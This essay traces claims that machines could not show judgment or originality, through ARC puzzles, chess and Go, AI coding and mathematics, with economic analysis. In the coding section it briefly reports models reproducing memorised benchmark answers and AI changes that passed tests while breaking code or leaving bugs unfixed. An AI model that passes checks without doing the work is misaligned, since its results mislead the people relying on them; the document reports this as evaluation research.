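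The gap on ARC itself has closed. *Results*, the scoreboard of ARC Prize, which runs the tests, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the original puzzles and 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 also score above 90 percent on both. Smaller systems have also improved. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best ARC-AGI-2 score in a competition for programs that can run offline rose from 24 percent to 91 percent in a year.

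GPT-6.2 also scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, an earlier model, used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize had predicted that people would stay ahead on this measure even after machines could finish the games. Astra scored 99.9 percent when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only its notes.

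These results are strong evidence against the idea that AI models cannot do abduction at all. They are weaker evidence that models can do it in research, because a solver can check a guessed rule against the example grids immediately and discard a hundred bad guesses with little effort. A biologist might need a career to check a hundred guesses about the cause of a disease. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

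### Why judgment could hold research back anyway

Judgment could become the bottleneck in research even if machines are good at it. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with one spent choosing the question and nine on everything else. If machines do the nine weeks' work a hundred times faster, each project takes 1.09 weeks and a researcher's output rises about 9.2-fold. If they do it instantly, each project takes one week and output rises tenfold, which is the most that speeding up that work can achieve.

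Now suppose a machine takes over choosing the questions and does it as well as the researcher, but in half a week each. Output doubles again, to a hundred projects a year. Choosing questions still takes up all the time, so it is still the bottleneck, but no person does it. So even if judgment limits research, human judgment may not stay valuable.

The formula in *AI in Science* has no such limit, since enough extra testing can make up for any slowness in choosing questions. That might be realistic for drug screening, where a laboratory can test thousands more molecules without a new question. The tenfold limit fits research in which each project cannot start until someone has chosen its question.

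The economist Charles Jones has applied similar arithmetic to the whole economy. Agrawal and colleagues cite his estimate that unlimited automation of all cognitive labor, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50 percent, because the remaining two-thirds would set the limit, as the one week does in the example.

Automating most of a job can be good for the people who do the rest. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that if machines take over 90 percent of a job, people will all work on the other 10 percent. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this depends partly on demand. For example, if choosing questions is the 10 percent left to researchers and funders want ten times as many projects, every researcher can choose questions full time. If funders want only twice as many, a fifth of the researchers are enough.

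In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) find that workers' incomes can rise under partial automation, because they can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks and do them better. Gans warns that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once employers can credibly automate those tasks too.

### The evidence that fell through

For a while, economists seemed to have direct evidence that scientists' judgment was gaining value. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released a paper about a large company whose materials scientists had started using AI to suggest new compounds. The most productive tenth of the scientists supposedly raised their output by 81 percent, while the less skilled gained little. His explanation was that the best scientists could tell which suggestions were promising, while others wasted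 time on false leads.

In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) contrasted this with a study of call centers by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in which AI raised productivity by 14 percent on average and by 34 percent among novices, but had little effect on the most experienced workers. The contrast seemed to fit the theory. Call center workers differed mainly in how well they could predict the best reply, and AI could make that prediction for them, but it could not supply the judgment in which scientists differed.

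But in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The article by Agrawal and colleagues, published in a magazine's June issue, does not mention this. The call center study is unaffected, but it supports only the claim that AI can replace skill at prediction, which is half of the contrast. The problems with the paper do not show that the theory is wrong, but the 81 percent figure is no longer evidence for it.

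### Earlier economists on what machines could not do

For decades, economists have been naming tasks they thought computers could not do. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that turning left across oncoming traffic involves so many factors that it was hard to imagine rules that could reproduce what a driver does. Google revealed its self-driving cars six years later, and driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities.

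Levy and Murnane were largely right that driving is hard to capture in rules. Agrawal and Goldfarb explain that programmers would have needed an almost infinite number of if-then statements to cover a city street. But this problem applied only to rule-based programming, and developers avoided it by recording millions of miles of human driving and training AI to predict what a driver would do.

David Autor, an economist at MIT, generalized the argument in 2014. Drawing on Polanyi, he wrote that tasks requiring flexibility, judgment and common sense had proved hard to automate because people could not state the rules they followed. He discussed machine learning as a possible way around this but found its results uneven at the time. His caution has held up better than an unqualified prediction would have. His March 2026 lecture slides, *LAIbor Economics*, still list as open questions which tasks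 AI can newly automate and which will be bottlenecks.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, made the most detailed forecast. In 2013 they estimated how susceptible 702 American occupations were to automation by computers over an unspecified period, perhaps a decade or two. They named three obstacles to automation: creative intelligence, social intelligence, and perceiving and handling objects in messy surroundings. They thought creativity was hard to automate because it was difficult to state what people value in creative work clearly enough to put it into a program. Modern models avoid this problem by learning from examples of the work.

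Frey and Osborne estimated about a 4 percent chance of automation for developers of software applications and 48 percent for computer programmers. AI agents now write much of the software at the companies that build them, so 4 percent looks too low for the task of writing code. It is harder to judge as a forecast about the occupation, because developers do more than write code and the forecast period may not have ended. Frey and Osborne also wrote in the same paper that computers might soon do much of software engineers' work, which is hard to reconcile with the 4 percent estimate.

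Seth Benzell and colleagues came closer in 2015, with an economic model in which programmers write the code that eventually displaces them, while workers with empathy and interpersonal skills keep their jobs. But this model also assumes which skills are safe. As Agrawal and colleagues point out, its result depends on the assumption that machines cannot replace workers with interpersonal skills.

### Economists who expect machines to do more of the research

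Jones has treated automated research as a real possibility. In 2024 he wrote that AI might match people at many cognitive tasks and "begin innovating itself", so that the number of human researchers would no longer limit growth. He used annual growth of 10 percent as a thought experiment. In his later model with Christopher Tonetti, automation eventually speeds up growth, but after twenty years output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been otherwise, because tasks that improve slowly hold back the rest.

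Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expected much less. Also in 2024, he estimated that AI would raise output by at most 0.9 percent over ten years. He left out any transformation of science because he thought such large advances were unlikely within the decade. His forecast runs to 2034, so it is too early to judge.

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model a world with abundant machine researchers. They conclude that in the short run, the most brilliant people should work on the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, AI may completely displace routine knowledge workers if it becomes nearly as efficient as those brilliant people.

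Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan imagine that much of science's understanding of the world will move from scientists' heads into AI models, while people design new instruments and ask about things the data does not yet capture. Agrawal and colleagues worry that scientists might then understand only fragments of what the models contain. They also note that current models often predict well without capturing the underlying causes.

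Tyler Cowen predicted a humbler role for people in his December 2024 Marginal Revolution post, *The future of the scientist in a world with advanced AI*. He expected AI to be better at building models and running the statistics, with human oversight consisting mostly of "nodding" or trying different prompts. People would gather the data by doing laboratory work, negotiating access to company records and promising confidentiality. They would still decide whether to film dolphins or whales, but they might not know whether an AI's suggestion to sample the blood of a different kind of gila monster was worth pursuing. In this account, scientists stay employed mainly because of their access to new data, an advantage they could keep even if a machine had better taste.

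## Intuition and originality in chess and Go

A century before electronic computers existed, people already denied that machines could be original. Board games later provided the first good tests of this claim, because anyone can see who won.

### Lovelace's note and Turing's reply

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She was describing this one machine, to warn readers against exaggerating its powers, though later writers often treat her remark as a claim about all machines. She also thought the engine would help science indirectly, because putting mathematics into a form it could use would show the mathematics in a new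 light.

Turing (1950), one of the founders of computer science, omitted the word "whatever" when he quoted Lovelace's sentence, but he read it carefully. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her words did not rule out machines that think for themselves, and that she had no evidence of any. He added that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including an original one if one is possible.

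Turing then took up a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. A critic could answer that being surprised was a creative act on Turing's part. Turing thought this changed the subject to consciousness, since being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much creativity.

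Turing also listed things people said a machine would never do, including falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience and doing "something really new". People seldom gave reasons for these claims. He suspected they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, most of which were ugly and built for one narrow purpose. He also noticed that explaining how a machine might do one of these things rarely impressed anyone, because the method was mechanical and so seemed "rather base".

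"Learn from experience" was among the first items that machines achieved. By the early 1960s, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved through learning, had beaten a former Connecticut champion.

### What Dreyfus said about chess

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus cited that victory in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, but argued that chess was different. He quoted a player who first noticed that an opponent's rook was undefended, and only then worked through moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". A person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move, too few to have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. Dreyfus thought that cues from all over the board, at the edge of the player's attention, made one area look promising. He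 said that both chess and Go required this "global intuition" as well as counting.

Dreyfus doubted that better rules would solve the problem. A chess program needs some definition of "danger", for example. Whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, who is ahead and whether a forced checkmate is coming, and some of these depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. He wrote that if programmers leave some of these factors out, the machine will play crudely, and if they try to include everything, the program will get stuck in this circularity and be unable to play.

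Many people remember a simpler claim, that a computer could not beat even a child, and CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of technology, reports that Dreyfus believed this. In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus does mention a ten-year-old novice who had beaten one of the early programs in 1960. He also writes that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", describing the programs of the day. According to *MacHack Attack*, a history on Chess.com, the computer scientist Seymour Papert and others at MIT arranged a game in 1967 between Dreyfus and a newer program, MacHack VI. Dreyfus lost, which refuted the claim about the child but did not settle whether programs would stall at some higher level. In 1972 he still expected them to, though he called it an empirical question how far they could get first.

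In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert accused Dreyfus more generally of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could work as evidence that none could.

### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It examined about 200 million positions a second. MacHack had once examined 26,000 positions in fifteen minutes of a tournament game, or about 29 a second, so Deep Blue was nearly seven million times as fast.

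Deep Blue judged positions by features that its designers had chosen and tuned. Dreyfus said that fixed definitions of this kind would lead to crude play, but he was wrong, because looking far ahead made up for much of their crudeness. A program doesn't need a perfect definition of when a piece is in danger if it can search until it reaches the position in which the piece has been captured.

His own treatment of checkers hinted at this. He thought computers could handle checkers because a program could look as many as twenty moves ahead, so the line he drew between checkers and chess depended partly on how fast computers were. The list of milestones in Google's *AlphaGo* has machines winning at checkers in 1994, only three years before chess.

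Deep Blue, which could only play chess, also overturned a guess by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone. He answered "No", but explained that there might be programs that could beat anyone at chess, and that these would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and might prefer to talk about poetry. He presented this as speculation. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis recalls that it seemed far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that this may be hindsight.

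Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter's later response: "so what?" He said that Deep Blue revealed nothing about how people play chess. This looks like the reaction Turing described, in which people lose interest in an ability once they know the method, although Hofstadter had always wanted AI to explain the mind and had distanced himself from the field early on because it mostly did not try. His objection is a reasonable view of what AI research should be for, but it doesn't make the prediction correct.

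### People and chess programs together

Dreyfus made one forecast in 1965 that proved accurate. He wrote that a chess player who zeroed in on an interesting area and then had a machine count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".

Kasparov tried something similar in 1998, in a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and programs. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with ordinary computers, beating grandmasters who also had machines. Kasparov credited their skill in directing several programs to look deeper into the right positions. At least in that tournament, knowing how to use the programs and when to doubt them mattered more than superior chess intuition. Scientists who work with AI agents may be in a similar situation.

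It is much harder to say when people stopped adding anything to a program's play. Teams were still doing well in freestyle events around 2014, but by the late 2010s many players thought that overruling a top program usually made the result worse. These are mostly impressions. Freestyle teams used different programs and computers, so a team might have won because of its hardware. A fair test would give both sides the same program and machine, and let a person help only one side.

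Such a test would have to be long, because the strongest programs usually draw. Suppose 95 of every 100 games are drawn and the team with a person wins 60 percent of the rest. It would then take about 2,000 games, about 100 of them decisive, to be reasonably sure that the advantage was not luck. The tournaments had far fewer games. The early human advantage is fairly well established, and it almost certainly shrank as programs improved, but any exact date for its disappearance is a guess.

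### AlphaGo

After Deep Blue, critics said that chess had been relatively simple and that Go would be the true test, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. The article quotes the astrophysicist Piet Hut, who said in 1997 that "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and added that it might take even longer. The scoring rule cannot count his prediction as overturned because "may" ruled nothing out, but it was a poor guide to what was coming.

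Go players place black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Google Research's *AlphaGo* describes the game as played mainly through "intuition and feel". Players can't tell much about who is ahead by counting pieces, and there are far too many possible continuations to search them all.

DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo* reports that AI experts had considered even 2030 an optimistic date for such a win.

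AlphaGo's designers used neural networks instead of writing down what good players know. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections. The first network, called the policy network, proposed moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts until it could predict the expert's move 57 percent of the time, according to PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game*. The previous record for a program was 44 percent.

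Copying experts would not have been enough to beat them, so DeepMind then had versions of the policy network play each other and rewarded wins. DeepMind also used positions from these games, each labeled with the eventual winner, to train a second network. This value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position.

During a match, AlphaGo combined both networks with a search. The policy network picked out a few promising moves, the search followed them and the likely replies, and the value network evaluated the resulting positions. AlphaGo also played some of these positions quickly to the end of the game to get a second estimate. With about 250 legal moves per turn, looking four moves ahead means examining 250⁴, or about 3.9 billion, positions. If the policy network keeps only five moves each time, 625 remain. Because the value network evaluates these positions, the program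 doesn't have to search the hundred or more moves that might be left in the game.

AlphaGo's design is close to Dreyfus's description of a human player. The policy network zeroes in on promising moves, the search counts out what follows, and the value network supplies something like a player's sense of who is ahead. Like intuition, the networks produce quick judgments without reasons. Dreyfus was right that counting out alone would not be enough for Go. But he had also written that major progress on such games would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only prototype. AlphaGo overturned that claim too, because its networks took some inspiration from the brain but ran on digital computers.

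An essay by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart contrasts two schools of AI. One manipulated symbols by logic, and the other simulated neurons and relied on learning and statistics. Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 argument was strongest against the first school. AlphaGo's networks belonged to the second and, like self-driving cars, avoided the need for explicit rules.

### Why a clear winner mattered

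A single game is weak evidence of how good any one move was, since a player can make a brilliant move and still lose. If a move raises the chance of winning from 50 to 52 percent, it would take about 2,500 games to distinguish that improvement from luck. A person playing one game a day would need almost seven years. Extra games take a computer little time, and the rules determine every result without an expert's opinion.

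According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, a version of AlphaGo that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 trained only by playing itself. It played 4.9 million games in three days, then beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Human games had given the 2016 version a useful start, but they weren't necessary to reach that level of skill.

The same signal lets a program depart from human habits. On move 37 of the second game against Lee, AlphaGo placed a stone in a spot so unusual that some professional commentators first took it for a mistake. AlphaGo put the chance of a human expert playing there at about one in ten thousand. Its search favored the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game, though the win doesn't prove how much the move contributed.

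Move 37 is good evidence against the broad version of Lovelace's objection, since no engineer knew how to tell the machine to play it. A critic might reply that people had still told the machine to win at Go, and that the move followed from its training. Turing's answer was that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught.

AlphaGo's intuition had gaps, however. In the fourth game Lee found an equally unexpected move, AlphaGo responded badly, and Lee won.

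### From Go to research taste

Some of what AlphaGo learned resembles research taste. It learned to pick a few promising moves from many and to judge whether an unfinished game was going well, much as a scientist has to choose among many options and judge whether a half-finished project is going well. AlphaGo learned these skills even though Go experts struggle to explain how they do the same, so the difficulty of putting research taste into words is a weak reason to expect it to remain human.

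Research most resembles chess and Go in tasks whose results can be checked, and much less in other tasks. The rules of Go determine the exact board position after any move, so AlphaGo could try out plans in simulation. A biologist usually has to run an experiment to find out what happens, because there is no complete set of rules for simulating it. Research also has no end point at which everyone agrees on whether it succeeded. A result may look useless for decades, or important until someone fails to repeat it.

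AlphaGo also never had to choose a problem. DeepMind picked the game, and the rules defined success.

Even if a machine proposed research ideas as unusual as move 37, it would find it harder than AlphaGo did to identify the good ones. Most ideas that experts consider very unlikely to work are bad. AlphaGo could learn to recognize the exceptions because it had played millions of games to the end, but few laboratories can test that many ideas.

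## The claim that machines could not write software

A computer can check a program much faster than a laboratory can check a scientific idea, but less conclusively than the rules of Go determine who won a game. A program may pass every test and still be hard to change later, or do something its users never needed. Doubts about machine programmers have also shifted toward abilities that are harder to test. People first doubted that machines could write programs at all, then, in turn, that they could write more than snippets, work in a large existing codebase, write code that others could maintain, and decide what to build. Most doubters were describing the tools of their day, often accurately, and few made dated forecasts.

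### Brooks and automatic programming

By the mid-1980s, people had been writing about "automatic programming" for almost 40 years, by which they meant having a computer produce a program from a statement of the problem. The computer scientist David Parnas argued in 1985 that the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers already had.

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) largely agreed. He knew of exceptions, such as systems that picked a method for solving certain differential equations and then generated the program. So a flat claim that machines could not write programs was already false. But a few numbers were enough to describe those problems, and Brooks found it "hard even to imagine" how the approach could extend to ordinary software. He did not say this was impossible, so later progress does not prove him wrong, though his remark would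 have badly misled a programmer who relied on it.

Brooks's essay is mainly about how much tools can help, though many people remember it as a claim about what machines cannot do. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential work is designing the concepts: what data the program holds, how the pieces relate, and what each operation does. The accidental work is expressing that design in a programming language and getting it to run on a particular machine. Eliminating the accidental work would bring a tenfold gain only if that work took up at least nine-tenths of all effort, and Brooks thought the share was much smaller. He therefore predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years.

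Brooks's 1986 forecast that no single development would bring a tenfold gain in software productivity within a decade expired in 1996. He also thought the nature of software made such a gain unlikely at any date, but this assumes that tools leave the essential work of designing the software's concepts to people. If a machine can do that work too, the time people spend on it no longer limits the gain.

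### From snippets to whole programs

In 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a language model trained on code from 54 million public projects. It powered GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) reported that Codex solved 28.8 percent of 164 short problems on the first attempt. Each step added to a task's description also cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three. GitHub warned that Copilot's suggestions might not work or even make sense. These were fair descriptions of Codex, and they gave people good reason to think of it as a tool for writing snippets.

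DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote short, complete programs in February 2022. It ranked around the middle in simulated entries to programming contests with thousands of human participants. For each problem it generated a huge number of candidate programs, ran them on the examples in the problem statement, discarded the roughly 99 percent that failed, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of the contest site Codeforces, said AlphaCode's results exceeded his expectations. He had been skeptical because even simple contest problems often require inventing an algorithm, which he considered the hardest part. Others pointed to AlphaCode's errors and the enormous number of attempts it needed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared these critics to people who meet a talking dog and complain that it is a poor orator.

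AlphaCode overturned the claim that machines could write only fragments, but it did not show that they could write long programs. Anthropic dates the shift to longer code in its own work to 2025 and 2026, when agents began to write and edit entire files. Before that, its staff mostly copied short pieces of code from a chatbot.

### Work in a real codebase

A contest problem comes with a full description and requires no knowledge of anyone else's code, but professional programmers mostly change large programs that other people wrote. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests the ability to make such changes, using real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests that will score it. The change must pass both the tests that fail until the bug is fixed and those that check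 that nothing else has broken.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, reported in October 2023 that the best model solved 1.96 percent of the tasks and that models could resolve only the simplest ones. According to Anthropic, scores rose in two years from the low single digits to near the maximum.

The highest fair score on SWE-bench was well below 100 percent. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review the tasks and keep 500 sound ones, which it called SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on this version too. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the decision. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82. In one, the tests looked for a function named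 "get_annotation", but the bug report never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score on the 500 tasks would be about 84 percent.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. The tasks came from public code that companies use for training, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their human solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Because flawed tests lowered scores while memorized answers raised them, a fair score is hard to estimate.

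The conclusion that models can fix bugs in real codebases does not depend on that one test. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which it found fewer signs of memorized answers. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3 percent on SWE-bench Pro in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*.

Evidence from working software is stronger still. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, the level Amodei had forecast for 2025, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 percent figure conservative, because its records don't capture all of Claude's code and the code not credited to Claude includes some generated by other software.

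But the share of code that AI writes can overstate its share of the work. An engineer might spend a day working out that one line should change, then have Claude write 400 lines of tests in a few minutes. Claude would have written 99.8 percent of the code but done a much smaller share of the job. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce four times as much, which Anthropic thinks was somewhat too high. So even at a company where AI writes most of the code, the gain across the whole job seems to be below the tenfold improvement that Brooks thought unlikely.

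Gains on single tasks have been much larger. In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The translation took 11 days with one engineer in charge, and the computing cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has reason to present the result favorably, but he admits he doubted at first that it would work.

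Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to express patterns from one language in the other, then tried the method on 3 files before applying it to all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of Claude then worked at the same time. One copy translated a file, and at least two others looked for mistakes, seeing only the changes and not the reasoning behind them. When a mistake kept recurring, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks, ran on the new version until they all passed.

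Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had also expected the project to fail. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) writes, "I didn't think the technology was there", and then, "But he did it". His account is valuable because he dislikes much else about the project. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which suggests that the new Bun is running on a very large number of computers.

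In another case, relayed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the payments company Stripe reported that the model made a change throughout a 50-million-line codebase in a day, work that would have taken a team more than two months.

These projects overturn the claim that machines cannot work in real codebases, but they don't contradict Brooks. Translating a program keeps its concepts and changes only the code that expresses them. That is almost entirely what he called accidental work, so his arithmetic allows a very large gain.

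### Code that others can maintain

Working code can still be hard for the next programmer to change if it ignores the project's conventions or repeats itself. Open-source projects have maintainers who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 changes by AI models without telling them who had written each one.

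The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore treated 68 percent as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Some had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally revise a change after a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The maintainers accepted many of the AI changes, which contradicts any blanket claim that machines cannot write code worth merging.

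The coding company Cognition built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard, described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and scoring rules for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some rules are "blockers", which cover faults that would make a maintainer refuse the change, and a solution that breaks one scores zero. A solution that passes all the blockers earns points for meeting the rules, including those on style and readability.

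One task is to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning message in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly to the screen, as before. The result looks the same to a user. But if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will go to the file, and the rest will still go to the screen. No ordinary test of the program's behavior would catch this problem, and the maintainer would not accept the code until it was fixed.

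Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 50 hardest tasks in June 2026, at 13.4 percent, until Fable 5 reached 29.3 percent the same month. The October version, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), has larger tasks and stricter rules. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6 percent on the previous version to 45.5 percent on this one, and Grok 4.7's fell from 47.6 to 28.6 percent. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

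Maintainers would probably reject no more than 50.9 percent of its changes, because a change that passes every blocker can still lose points for style. People might not score 100 percent either, since METR's maintainers turned down nearly a third of the human changes. The score also calls for caution because Cognition sells its own coding agent, and Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside page on the earlier version, is labelled "Not enough info".

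Anthropic is more optimistic about its own code. Many of its staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's staff mostly judge work in a codebase they know, with engineers directing Claude as it goes, whereas FrontierCode requires an agent to infer what a maintainer wants from a short description.

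The Bun rewrite is weaker evidence about maintainability than its size suggests. Sumner finds the new code as easy to follow as the old, but the translation copied its structure from code that people had designed. Kelley objects to shipping a million lines that people have not reviewed, and asks why anyone should trust the tests to catch mistakes in the new code when they missed so many in the old. Sumner read a lot of the code and had other copies of Claude review all of it, but Kelley's objection has some merit, because the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, since fixed. One occurred because Claude copied a line almost word for word, but Rust drops that kind of line from the version that users run, so a feature stopped working only in that version.

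The claim that machines cannot write maintainable code has proved partly wrong. Machines have met maintainers' standards on many changes, but they do not yet do so reliably on large or difficult ones.

### Deciding what to build

Brooks thought the hardest single part of building software was "deciding precisely what to build". Clients do not know exactly what they want, he wrote, and cannot specify it fully until they have tried some versions. He recommended building quick prototypes for them to react to. Prototypes take much less work to build with AI agents, so a client can now try several in a week and reject most of them. The client still decides what to build, but can decide faster.

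The claim that machines cannot choose what to build as well as skilled people still stands, although any chatbot will suggest an app and write it. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgment about goals, in engineering as well as research. Cognition writes that models struggle to infer what users intend, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of a change. Sumner decided to rewrite Bun, to use Rust, to translate everything at once and to keep the design the same.

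There is less evidence about whether Claude can decide what to build than about whether it can write code. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76 percent of Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude. But engineers had chosen the problems. Anthropic gives no comparable score for deciding what a team should build next quarter, and the fact that Sumner made the choices doesn't show that Claude would have made bad ones.

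| Form of the claim | Statement close to it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cannot write programs | Brooks, 1986, on ordinary software | Overturned, though his own wording is too vague to score |
| They can write snippets but not whole programs | Chen and colleagues, 2021, on Codex's trouble with longer tasks | Overturned |
| They cannot work in a real codebase | Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023, on the models of the time | Overturned |
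| They cannot write code that others can maintain | METR, 2026, on models from 2024 and 2025 | Overturned in part |
| They cannot choose what to build as well as skilled people | Anthropic, 2026, on Claude | Standing |

### Why machines learned to code early

Code meets most of the conditions for a checkable task. A test can run in seconds, thousands of tests can run at once, and a failure often shows where the fault lies. Programmers had also been writing tests for decades, so AI developers had a huge supply of them. Some programming languages have further checks built in. Sumner chose Rust partly because its compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been crashing Bun.

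There are also many examples of software problems and their solutions. Public projects keep a history of their changes, which often includes a bug report, the code that fixed the bug and a test showing that the fix worked. These records are close to a labeled collection of problems and good answers, which AI developers lack for choosing research problems.

The claims were proved wrong roughly in order of how easily the work could be checked, starting with the easiest. A test can score a short program at once, but a maintainer has to read a change to judge its quality, and a company may need months of sales to learn whether it built the right product. The size of the tasks explains this order less well. The Bun rewrite was enormous, yet Claude finished it in 11 days with a million automatic checks to guide it. In METR's sample, where the human fixes averaged only about 17 lines, models often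 passed the tests but failed the review. If research follows the same pattern, machines may learn to do large projects that can be scored automatically before small ones that only an experienced scientist can judge.

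## The claim that machines could not do research mathematics

A proof without gaps settles its theorem for good, while tests can leave doubts about a program. Once somebody has written a proof out in enough detail, a computer can check it line by line. If machines take over the most checkable work first, mathematics should have been among the first kinds of research they took over. Many mathematicians expected it to remain human much longer, because they thought finding a proof was a matter of beauty, insight or understanding.

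### Beauty, rules and Gödel's theorem

In a 1908 lecture on mathematical invention, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described one of his own discoveries. After weeks of work on a new class of functions, he went on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto an omnibus, he suddenly saw that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He thought the unconscious mind forms a great many combinations of ideas, and that only those that appeal to a mathematician's sense of beauty reach consciousness. Since most combinations are useless, he concluded that "invention is discernment, choice". He believed the most fruitful combinations often join ideas from distant fields.

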